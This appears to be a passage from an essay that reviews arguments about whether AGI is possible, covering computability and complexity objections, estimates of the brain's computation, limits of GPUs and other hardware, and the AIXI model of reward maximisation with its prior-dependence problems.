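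One of their examples is an engine block, which is made to power a car but can also serve as a paperweight, and its corner can crack coconuts. A robot that had stored the block as "paperweight" could not derive "coconut opener" from that label.

The weak step is the claim about programs. A designer who fixes an alphabet of 26 letters has not fixed a list of the sentences that people can write with it. Similarly, a robot that represented the block by its shape, weight and hardness could simulate dropping a coconut on it and find that the shell breaks, even if no programmer had considered coconuts. Roli and his co-authors could reply that a designer still chose shape, weight and hardness as categories. However, a network that learns from raw camera images doesn't need anyone to choose those categories. Its camera has a fixed set of pixels, but an animal also has a fixed set of sense organs.

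Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman also have to explain why a simulated organism would fail. If a computer can simulate the physics of a brain, the simulated brain should discover the coconut trick whenever the real one would. To reject this conclusion, they must deny that a Turing machine can simulate the physical processes in an organism. The lack of a complete list of uses doesn't show that such a simulation is impossible, because a simulation of physics works with particles or cells and doesn't need the list.

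GPT-6 Astra scores highly on ARC-AGI-3, where nobody tells the system its goal. This is evidence against the idea that programs can pursue only purposes that somebody listed for them. But the benchmark's environments are designed by people and permit only a small set of actions, so they are much simpler than a workshop or a forest.

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman also emphasise that an organism must keep itself alive, which gives it goals of its own, whereas a robot gets its goals from people. This is a real difference between animals and present machines, but a system could be very good at finding new uses for things while pursuing goals that somebody else gave it.

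### Complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe, who works in AI, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue from the mathematics of complex systems that no computer will ever emulate human intelligence. They reason that a computer can run only what somebody can model mathematically, that the human mind and body form a complex system, and that nobody can model such a system accurately enough to reproduce its behaviour. A complex system takes in energy from outside, its parts and their interactions change over time, and its behaviour depends on its context and history. It therefore never settles into a stable pattern, and past samples of its behaviour do not reliably represent the future. In their view, machine learning does not help, because it needs training samples that represent the cases to come.

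They reject the premise that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process, at least if people have to be able to write the simulation. But their argument seems to confuse predicting a system with building one that resembles it. Weather is chaotic, so nobody can forecast a particular storm's path a month ahead, yet weather models produce realistic storms. Similarly, an AGI would have to say something that an intelligent person might say, without having to predict what a particular person will say.

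Landgrebe and Smith could answer that small errors in a model of the brain might accumulate until its output was nonsense. That is possible, and nobody has simulated a whole human brain to find out. But their argument also depends on the assumption that a machine must emulate human intelligence to equal it, and chess programs beat the best human players without modelling their brains.

Landgrebe and Smith's point about training data is stronger. A system trained on the past may fail when the world changes, and good scores on a fixed set of questions can't rule this out. But people also learn from a past that never repeats exactly. To prove that this problem makes general intelligence impossible to compute, and not just difficult, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that people overcome it by a means no program could use.

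### Learning human behaviour in reasonable time

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, and therefore that a program could in principle reproduce it. They claim to prove that finding such a program by learning from data is intractable.

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, n. For n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes in a thousandth of a second. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps would take the same computer about 40 trillion years.

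The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with something a human might do in it. The examples come from a probability distribution D. For each situation there is a set Bₛ of human-like behaviours within the larger set B of all possible behaviours. Dr Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, such that

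Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that A does something human-like in a situation drawn from D. The fraction on the right is the probability that a behaviour picked at random is human-like, and ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If 4 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, A only has to pick a human-like one slightly more than 0.4% of the time. Dr Ingenia's method doesn't have to find such a program on every attempt, as long as its probability of success is not negligible.

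Van Rooij and colleagues also make the task easier in other ways. The data contain no errors, and Dr Ingenia can collect as many examples as time allows and use any present or future learning method. A suitable program is certain to exist. They also allow for the possibility that this program runs quickly, so that the only difficulty is finding it.

The proof is by reduction, which shows that a fast solution to one problem would give a fast solution to another already known to be hard. The hard problem here is called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives a size limit k and samples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. It must determine which of two cases holds, and it is guaranteed that one does. Either some efficient program within the limit predicts y from x every time, or no program within the limit does noticeably better than a coin toss. A result that Shuichi Hirahara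 published in 2022 implies that no fast method can reliably tell these cases apart, even though they are very different.

Now suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method M. It would solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Give M the samples, treating each x as a situation and each y as the human behaviour, with K equal to k.
2. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
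4. If it does clearly better than chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, M must sometimes find one that beats chance. If each run has a 10% probability of success, for example, 50 runs will all fail only about 0.5% of the time. If no program within the limit beats chance, M can't find one. M therefore can't exist, because this whole procedure is fast and would solve a problem that has no fast solution.

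Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the near future will be a "decoy", which may look human in casual tests but will differ from people in exponentially many situations. They also apply the result to separate abilities such as language and reasoning, because engineers who could build each ability quickly and then combine them quickly would have a fast way to build the whole.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that D changes its meaning during the argument. D is first the distribution of human behaviour, but in the reduction M receives samples from whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, which may be unrelated to human behaviour. A method that learned human behaviour well could fail on those samples, in which case it would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction.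 The proof therefore rules out a method that works for every distribution a computer can efficiently sample, but not one that works for human behaviour. Computer scientists have already known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions cannot be learned from examples.

The same reasoning would wrongly imply that tasks computers have already learned are intractable. The mathematics is unchanged if we replace "human behaviour" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection of images, yet neural networks learned to label those photographs in 2012. The reasoning would also make Guerzhoy's even simpler example intractable, though a computer can clearly learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

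Such tasks are learnable because they have structure. Human chess moves nearly always obey the rules of chess, and neighbouring parts of a photograph tend to be related. A learning method has an inductive bias, which is a built-in tendency towards some patterns over others. It can succeed when this bias suits the data. Convolutional networks, the kind that performed well on ImageNet, have a bias that suits natural images.

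One could try to repair the proof by finding human behaviour that really is unlearnable. For example, people can carry out algorithms with pencil and paper, and some algorithms scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody could work out the method from the results. Guerzhoy doubts this helps, because the task may become much easier if the data include the written steps. And if someone deliberately leaves out essential information, such as the secret key to a code, we can conclude nothing interesting about intelligence from a failure to learn the rest.

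Guerzhoy's objection seems to refute the claim that the theorem proves AGI by learning to be infeasible. It doesn't show that AGI by learning is feasible, and Guerzhoy says he hasn't proved that human behaviour is learnable. Children offer some evidence that it is, since they learn to behave like people within two decades, although they start with biases that evolved over a very long time. An AGI's task is also easier in one respect, because it has to perform as well as people but doesn't have to behave like them.

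Even a repaired proof would probably rest on assumptions about which problems are hard, and computer scientists have not proved the main ones. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 2026. According to this hypothesis, the time needed to solve a certain family of logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. If one of the refutations holds up, those puzzles can be solved faster than most experts believed, though the methods could still be far too slow to use.

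## Whether conventional hardware is enough

An ordinary computer with enough memory can run any generally intelligent program, because any universal computer can simulate any other. A laptop, for example, can run games written for a 1980s console by imitating the console's processor one instruction at a time. So unless the brain does something that no Turing machine can do, new hardware can only change how long a computation takes and how much memory and energy it uses. These differences still matter, since a machine that took a thousand years to answer a question would not match human ability.

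### How much computation a brain does

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts. He measured computation in floating-point operations, which are arithmetic steps such as additions and multiplications. His main method estimates how many operations a second are needed to model the brain's mechanisms. Signals cross the synapses between the brain's roughly 10¹¹ neurons some 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ times a second. If modelling each crossing takes between 1 and 100 operations, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

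The estimate must also include the computation that determines when each neuron fires. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a detailed model of a neuron's electrical behaviour, take about 1,200 operations per neuron per millisecond, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ a second for the whole brain. Carlsmith thinks this is more detail than the brain's performance requires. A simpler model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich reproduces many of the same firing patterns with about a hundredth of the operations. Learning might double the total if brains learn in roughly the way artificial neural networks do, but neuroscientists don't agree on how brains learn.

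Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and he gives less than a 10% chance that matching it takes more than 10²¹. Both estimates assume that someone has written or trained the right software. He adds that neuroscientists have no consensus on how much computation is needed and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

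NVIDIA launched its Rubin graphics processor (GPU) in January 2026. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* lists the chip's speed as 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, four times Carlsmith's central figure. Programs rarely reach a chip's rated speed. Together AI, which rents out GPUs, puts typical use in its *Research POV* (2025) at about 20% of the rated speed in training and often below 10% when a finished model is running. The table assumes 5% of the rated speed in its last two columns, and 2.5 kilowatts of power for each GPU.

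| Brain's operations per second | Rubin GPUs at full speed | Rubin GPUs at 5% of full speed | Power at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 125 watts |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.25 | 5 | 12.5 kilowatts |
| 10¹⁷ | 25 | 500 | 1.25 megawatts |
| 10²¹ | 250,000 | 5 million | 12.5 gigawatts |

Training a system takes far more computation than running it. A brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 6 × 10²³ in twenty years. NVIDIA describes a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs. At 20% of their rated speed, those GPUs would perform the same number of operations in five and a half hours. But current AI systems learn much less from each example than children do. If a machine needed a thousand times as much computation as a child, training it at the same site would take about 230 days.

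### Energy and Landauer's limit

The brain runs on about 20 watts. NVIDIA's site uses 2.5 kilowatts for each GPU, including a share of the cooling and other equipment, or 125 times as much as the brain. The brain's efficiency depends on how much computation it does. If it does 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 30 times as many operations per joule as a Rubin GPU at full speed. At 10¹⁷, it performs about 3,000 times as many, and at 10¹³ the GPU is more efficient.

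Even a large disadvantage may not matter much in practice. The five GPUs in the second row of the table cost far more to buy than to power. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, their electricity costs $30 a day, which is less than many office workers earn in two hours.

Physics may also limit how many operations the brain can perform. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts could power at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations per second than that. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that matching the brain requires more, but he doesn't consider the argument conclusive. A physical process can in principle compute without erasing anything,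 and a digital computer might need many operations to imitate one efficient step in a cell.

A Rubin GPU uses about 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, some 200 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. Multiplying two numbers in ordinary circuits erases many bits, perhaps a thousand, but the GPU still uses about 200,000 times the minimum for that many. Landauer's limit is therefore no obstacle to present computers. They will reach the practical limits on shrinking transistors, removing heat and moving data much sooner.

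### Moving data

A conventional computer keeps its memory separate from its processor and has to move data between them. Mark Horowitz, an engineer at Stanford, estimated in 2014 that multiplying two 32-bit numbers used about 4 picojoules of energy, while fetching 64 bits from main memory used 1,300 to 2,600.

Fetching data also takes time. A language model with 100 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, fills 200 gigabytes. For each short piece of text the model produces, the GPU must read every parameter and do about 200 billion operations. A Rubin GPU reads 22 terabytes a second, so the reading takes 9 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.05 milliseconds, which leaves the processor idle more than 99% of the time.

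Companies reduce the waste by serving many users at once. The GPU fetches each parameter once and applies it to every user's text. With around 180 users, the arithmetic takes as long as the fetching. According to *Dwarkesh Reiner Pope LLM training and serving*, serving one request at a time can cost up to a thousand times as much per piece of text. The model's stored record of each conversation remains a problem, because users can't share it.

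Slow memory makes the machine expensive to run, but not slow by human standards. Even with one user, it takes 9 milliseconds to produce each piece of text, or about 110 pieces a second, which is far faster than anyone speaks.

Memory would be a more serious obstacle to a program that copied the brain synapse by synapse. Carlsmith reports that Izhikevich's simulation of a whole brain would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its synapses, so Izhikevich's program recalculated the brain's wiring at every step instead. Storing the strengths would take about 35,000 Rubin GPUs, nearly all of NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site. With a tenth as many synapses and one byte for each, 350 GPUs would be enough. That is still far more than the arithmetic requires, which is why Carlsmith warns against inferring a hardware requirement directly from his figures.

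Engineers have responded by bringing memory closer to the processor. The Stanford CS149 (2025) course slides describe high-bandwidth memory, in which manufacturers stack memory chips beside the processor and connect the layers with vertical wires. NVIDIA's P100 GPU had this kind of memory in 2016. The newer Rubin GPU reads data about 30 times as fast but does 16-bit arithmetic about 190 times as fast, so the gap between memory speed and arithmetic speed has grown.

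### Data centres in 2026

The last row of the table assumes that Carlsmith's central estimate is a million times too low. At full speed, 250,000 Rubin GPUs would use 625 megawatts. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes estimates that OpenAI had about 2 gigawatts of computing equipment at the end of 2025 and that Anthropic would have about 3 by the end of 2026. These are guesses from contracts and interviews. If they are roughly right, either company has enough power for 10²¹ operations a second at full speed, but neither has the 12.5 gigawatts needed at 5% of full speed.

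Electricity limits how fast computing capacity can grow, since a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Manufacturing limits it too, since one company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. These limits could keep AGI expensive or restrict the number of copies in use, but they would prevent it altogether only if a single AGI needed a large share of the world's supply of electricity or chips.

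Some engineers doubt that the largest machines are necessary. While working on Microsoft's training clusters, Lockwood gave a talk describing the enormous scale of AI supercomputers. A year later, he reversed that emphasis in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026).

### Dettmers and Fu

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University known for running AI models on low-precision numbers, believes physical limits will prevent AGI. *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) starts from the claim that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. AI could meet this demand while GPUs improved exponentially. Dettmers thinks GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018 and that GPUs have since gained only from one-time improvements, such as faster memory and lower-precision numbers. In his view, each further advance now costs exponentially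 more money, which leaves one or two more years of scaling.

Dan Fu, of the University of California San Diego and Together AI, published a reply within days. It argues, in Together AI's summary, that present systems are nowhere near their theoretical limits. Together AI sells computing power and so has an interest in this conclusion, but anyone who disagrees still has to address Fu's figures.

NVIDIA launched its Rubin GPUs a month after Dettmers declared that GPUs would no longer improve meaningfully. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reports NVIDIA's claims that Rubin runs models 5 times as fast as the previous generation, Blackwell, and trains them 3.5 times as fast. Both claims are for 4-bit numbers, and Lockwood labels a 4-bit figure for Rubin systems "sparse", meaning it counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. On 16-bit numbers,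 Rubin is only about 1.6 times as fast as Blackwell, which fits Dettmers's claim that most recent gains come from lower precision. But Rubin's memory, the part Dettmers considers the bottleneck, is nearly three times as fast as Blackwell's.

They also disagree about how much more can be gained from lower precision. Dettmers thinks 4-bit numbers are the last useful step, because going lower either saves memory but slows computation, or speeds up computation but uses more memory. Fu points out that developers have barely begun to train models with 4-bit numbers. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* claims that they make training 1.9 times as fast as 8-bit numbers do and triple peak speed when a model is in use. It also reports that converting the model DeepSeek-R1 to 4 bits left its scores on knowledge and reasoning tests within about 1% of the 8-bit version's. Both men could be right,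 because 4-bit numbers could be the last useful reduction in precision and still be mostly unused.

Fu also sees room for improvement in the time processors spend idle. If engineers raised processor utilisation in training from 20% to 40%, the same chips would do twice the work, and adding the gain from 4-bit numbers would bring that to nearly four times. The gain from better utilisation is useful but limited, since even 100% would give only five times the work done at 20%. Dettmers can also reply that processors are often idle because they are waiting for data, so using them fully would require solving the memory problem he describes.

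Fu has a stronger point about timing. He calls models a "lagging indicator", because the models of late 2025 were trained on older chips, and clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs had yet to show results. Dettmers had suggested that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath rose steeply during 2026, which counts against a plateau, although Dettmers's deadline for the end of scaling doesn't pass until 2027.

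Dettmers also argues that the transformer, the design behind current language models, is close to physically optimal, so better software can't keep progress going either. Yet he says that two small Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, reached frontier performance without many resources, which suggests that software still matters. The notes to his January 2026 debate with Fu on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?*, list designs beyond the classic transformer among the developments to watch that year.

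Part of the dispute is about how to define AGI. Dettmers's definition includes the ability to do physical work, and he expects robots to have little economic impact because data about the physical world are expensive to collect. This objection doesn't apply if the definition is limited to cognitive tasks.

He also compares digital computers to human brains, which he says can't grow larger because a pregnant woman couldn't get enough energy from food to support a bigger brain in both herself and her baby. He says computers are approaching a similar limit. But a data centre can draw far more power than a person gets from food. A 100-megawatt site uses as much power as five million brains.

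Dettmers never estimates how much computation AGI needs, which is the main gap in his case. If he is right about GPUs, computers will not get much better than they are now. That would rule out AGI only if AGI needs much more computation than today's computers provide, and a modest data centre could reach most of Carlsmith's range.

### Neuromorphic, analogue and quantum machines

A reader commenting on Dettmers's essay objected that it ignored analogue devices such as memristors, components whose resistance can store a number. An analogue chip stores a model's parameters as resistances and applies the inputs as voltages. By Ohm's law, the current through each component is the voltage divided by the resistance, so each component multiplies its input by the inverse of its resistance. Joining the wires adds the currents. The chip therefore does its arithmetic where the parameters are stored.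 The disadvantage is noise, because no two components behave exactly alike.

*Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (Leroux et al., 2025) estimates that an analogue design could run attention, one part of a language model, with as little as one ten-thousandth of the energy a GPU uses. Leroux and colleagues simulated the circuits and did not build a chip that runs a whole model. Microsoft researchers did build an analogue computer that calculates with light, described in *Nature* in 2025, but it ran models with only a few thousand parameters. They project that a larger machine could be a hundred times as efficient as a GPU.

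Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain in another way. They keep memory beside many small processing units, which send signals only when there is new information to pass on and use little energy the rest of the time. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Steven Abreu et al., 2025) describes a language model with 370 million parameters adapted to run on an Intel neuromorphic chip. In preliminary results, it ran up to three times as fast as transformer models on a small GPU and used half the energy. The saving is useful, but the model was hundreds of times smaller than leading ones.

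Quantum computers can solve some problems much faster than a conventional computer can with any known method. In October 2025 Google reported that its Willow chip had run a physics calculation 13,000 times as fast as one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Nobody has shown a comparable advantage in training or running a large AI model. Grover's algorithm, a general quantum method, searches N possibilities in about √N steps. It would search a trillion possibilities in about a million steps, but each step is much slower than a step on a GPU.

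The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture implies, roughly, that very large quantum speed-ups depend on special structure in a problem. Genewein and colleagues mention that an AI system proposed a proof in 2026. If the proof is correct, quantum hardware is less likely to speed up intelligence in general.

If the brain relied on large-scale quantum effects, the time a digital computer needed to simulate it might grow exponentially with the number of interacting parts. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that such effects in neurons would vanish within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while a neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire. Most physicists and neuroscientists therefore doubt that the brain uses them to compute.

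### Programs that die with their hardware

In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described what would be lost by switching to analogue hardware. Digital computers use energy to make every transistor behave reliably as either on or off, so the same program gives the same results on any machine. Hinton calls such programs immortal because their knowledge survives when a machine breaks.

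An analogue machine could save energy by letting its components vary and learning to use their peculiarities. Its parameters would then be of little use in a machine with different components, so its knowledge would be lost when its hardware failed. Hinton calls this mortal computation. Another machine could acquire the knowledge only by learning from the first one's examples, as a pupil learns from a teacher. Digital copies of a model can learn from different data and then combine their parameter changes, which transfers far more information than speech does.

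Mortal machines also need a different way to learn. Backpropagation, the usual method, needs an exact description of the calculation to work out how each parameter affected an error. No such description is available for an analogue machine with unknown peculiarities. Hinton's alternative adjusts each layer of a network separately, so that the layer responds strongly to real data and weakly to false data. On a standard test of handwritten digits, it misclassified about 1.4% of images, close to backpropagation's error rate, but it was somewhat slower and generalised less well on several small problems.

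An AGI on mortal hardware would fit the theorists' picture of a program with a utility function less easily. A programmer can type a utility function into a digital machine, inspect it and copy it to another machine, but nobody could install one in a mortal machine by copying parameters. Its makers would have to train each machine towards the behaviour they wanted.

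## AIXI, the formal model of a reward-maximising general intelligence

AIXI is the best-developed mathematical basis for the third part of the claim, that an AGI would maximise a utility or reward function. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 as a definition of the ideal agent for an unknown world. No one could run AIXI as a program, but it is an equation that determines which action an agent should take next, given everything the agent has done and observed so far.

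### How AIXI chooses an action

At each step AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. It starts with no knowledge of its environment, which might be a card game, a factory or a stock market. Hutter dealt with this by giving AIXI a hypothesis for every environment that a computer program could simulate.

There are infinitely many such programs, so AIXI can't give them all equal weight. It uses a prior (the weights before any observations) that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. A program q that is |q| bits long gets a weight of 2^(−|q|), so each extra bit halves the weight. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program about a millionth.

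Solomonoff's prior is a numerical version of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrate it in *Universal Intelligence* with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people expect 10 next, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same first four numbers and then 58. The rule "add 2" is shorter, so the prior gives it more weight.

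Each program predicts a definite percept for every action. When the actual percept differs from the prediction, AIXI discards the program, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under the remaining programs.

Suppose only two hypotheses are left and the second program is one bit longer than the first. The second then has half the weight of the first, so their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. Going left pays 1 if the first hypothesis is true and nothing otherwise. Going right pays 3 if the second is true and nothing otherwise. With one step left, the expected rewards are:

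- Left: 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.67
- Right: 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 3 = 1

AIXI goes right, although the hypothesis that favours going right is probably false. A reward of 0 would rule out that hypothesis, and AIXI would then go left if it had another turn.

Suppose a third action, waiting, gives a reward of 1.1 under both hypotheses. AIXI then waits if one step is left, but goes right first if two are left. If the second hypothesis is true, it gets 3 twice. If not, it gets 0, learns which hypothesis is true, then waits and gets 1.1. The expected total is 1/3 × 6 + 2/3 × 1.1 = 2.73, compared with 2.4 for going left first and 2.2 for waiting twice. As Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI needs no separate rule for exploring, because it explores whenever the expected value of what it might learn is high enough.

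The full formula is:

aₜ = argmax(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ) 2^(−|q|)

The round brackets after argmax, max and Σ show what each one ranges over. The symbols mean:

- aₜ is the action at step t, and eₜ is the percept that follows it, made up of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ.
- m is the last step of the agent's life, so rₜ + … + rₘ is all the reward still to come.
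- U is a universal Turing machine, which works like a programming language in which one can write any program q.
- The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that output exactly the percepts e₁ to eₘ when given the actions a₁ to aₘ. Programs that got the past wrong are excluded.
- Each Σ(e) adds up the results for all possible percepts, and each max(a) picks the best later action. The argmax at the front picks the action with the highest result.

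The calculation has the same branching form as the earlier equations for v(h) and v(ha). Hibbard obtains AIXI from those equations by using Solomonoff's prior as the environment model and the current reward as the utility.

### The sense in which AIXI is optimal

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence weights environments in much the same way as AIXI weights its hypotheses. The score of an agent with policy π is:

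Υ(π) = Σ(μ in E) 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward can't exceed 1. V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it does well in only one environment, which is fairly complex. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, since it can exploit basic regularities in almost any environment. A program that also looks ahead scores higher still. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide gets a small reward for resting. Climbing gives no reward, but sliding down gives sixteen times the reward for resting at that step. A program that considers only the next reward stays at the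 bottom, except when it climbs by chance.

AIXI has the highest possible score, meaning that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. Other agents can still beat it in particular environments. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?". The player keeps a note by answering "Yes", but if the thirteenth answer is "Yes", the questioner shoots the player. A sensible player has learned by then to say "Yes" and dies, while a player who never noticed the pattern may survive.

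An agent that starts with knowledge of its world also has an advantage over AIXI. Hibbard wouldn't want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it would have to learn about roads from scratch. Genewein and colleagues think it is fairer to give AIXI a trained model's training data before comparing the two. Even then, a specialised system might do better than AIXI on a narrow set of tests, though AIXI would overtake it as the range of tests grew.

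### Whether the measure shows that AGI must maximise reward

The measure of intelligence is based on the reward an agent obtains, so the most intelligent possible agent is bound to be one whose actions maximise reward. It doesn't follow that general intelligence consists in maximising reward. Similarly, the winner of a decathlon is whoever collects the most points, but we can't infer from this that athletes think about points while they run.

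Legg and Hutter chose reward for practical reasons. They wanted to test one agent on many goals, so they couldn't build a single goal into it. Describing each goal in words would have limited the test to agents that understand language. A reward signal lets the tester set different goals for the same agent without using language, provided that a reward can express each goal.

Legg and Hutter also considered an agent that is intelligent but has no objective. They argued that its intelligence would be unobservable and "of no practical consequence". Yet a system that answers difficult questions seems to show its intelligence even if the only objective belongs to the person asking. Legg and Hutter could reply that answering correctly is then the objective of the test, but the system being tested needn't represent that objective.

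Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that a computable policy can come as close as one likes to AIXI's score. The policy looks up AIXI's first k actions in a table, then repeats an arbitrary action forever. If each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, a table of 44 steps is enough to get within 0.01 of AIXI's score.

Such a table would have about 18 trillion entries even with only two possible percepts at each step, and nobody knows how to work out what the entries should be. But it would score almost perfectly on the measure without containing any hypotheses or a reward function, and without comparing possible futures. A high score therefore doesn't show that a system pursues a goal represented inside it. An AGI also only needs to match people, which presumably requires a much lower score.

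### Incomputability

No program can implement AIXI exactly, because calculating the weights requires knowing which programs output the percepts observed so far. Some programs run for ever without producing the next percept, and no general method can identify them all because the halting problem is uncomputable. A program can approximate AIXI by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but this soon becomes intractable because each extra bit of program length doubles the number of programs to run.

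More sophisticated approximations of AIXI restrict the hypotheses it considers. Joel Veness and colleagues built one around 2010 that learned to play a simplified Pac-Man with some success. The universal intelligence measure has the same difficulty as AIXI. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that it can be computed only in the limit, so turning it into a practical test is not straightforward.

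This creates a tension between two parts of the original claim. If an AGI is a computer program, it is not AIXI, and theorems about AIXI apply to it only as far as it resembles AIXI. The lookup table shows that a system can score close to AIXI while using a completely different mechanism.

### The choice of universal machine

Solomonoff's weights depend on the universal machine U, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. This does little harm to prediction. Any universal machine can run a translator for any other, so changing machines lengthens every program by at most the length of the translator and adds at most a fixed number of prediction errors. An agent that acts can lose much more, because a bad prior may stop it from ever trying the action that would show that the prior is wrong.

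Leike and Hutter prove this with what they call a dogmatic prior. It works as follows:

1. Pick any computable policy, such as always sitting still.
2. Define an environment called hell. While the agent follows the policy, hell produces exactly the percepts that the usual mixture of hypotheses would predict. If the agent ever departs from the policy, hell pays 0 for ever.
3. Choose a universal machine on which hell has a very short program and so a large weight.

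In one version of the proof, hell has a probability of 91% and all other hypotheses together have 9%. Leike and Hutter scale rewards so that an agent's value always lies between 0 and 1. Departing from the policy is therefore worth at most 0.09, so AIXI sits still as long as it expects more than 0.1 from sitting still. Experience can't correct it, because as long as it follows the policy, it observes the same things whether or not it is in hell. The machine can run any of a normal machine's programs with at most 4 extra bits, so it doesn't have to be very different from a normal one.

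With a dogmatic prior, AIXI might correctly predict only a third of the bits in a sequence, while tossing a coin would get half of them right. Its intelligence can be close to the minimum when the measure of intelligence is based on a normal machine. But for every computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a machine that makes that policy score close to the maximum when the measure is based on it.

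Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy is Pareto optimal. Their proof uses the fact that wherever another policy chooses a different action, there is an environment that gives a reward of 1 forever after to an agent that follows the original policy at that point, and 0 forever after to one that doesn't.

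Another of their priors makes all actions look equally good to an AIXI with a finite lifetime. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a prior that stops AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, from taking any action.

One possible remedy is to rule out these machines as too strange for anyone to choose. Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but there is no accepted definition of a natural machine, and a serious attempt to find one in 2010 failed. Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. Tor Lattimore designed an agent that does this, and its average performance approaches the best possible whichever machine it uses. However, it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

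*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but objects to using Occam's razor to weight those environments.

These results weaken even the claim that maximising expected reward is sufficient for general intelligence. An agent can perfectly maximise the reward it expects under its prior and still never move. AIXI's intelligence depends as much on a good prior as on maximising reward, and the theory doesn't specify which priors are good.

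### An agent outside its own world

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, and nothing in the game can change how the player thinks. Similarly, AIXI considers no hypothesis in which an event in the world rewrites its policy. But a real AGI would run on a physical machine that someone could damage or reprogram. Researchers call an agent embedded if it treats itself as part of the world it acts in.

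AIXI can't include itself among its hypotheses, because they are all computable and AIXI is not. For the same reason, it can't exactly model an opponent that is also an AIXI.

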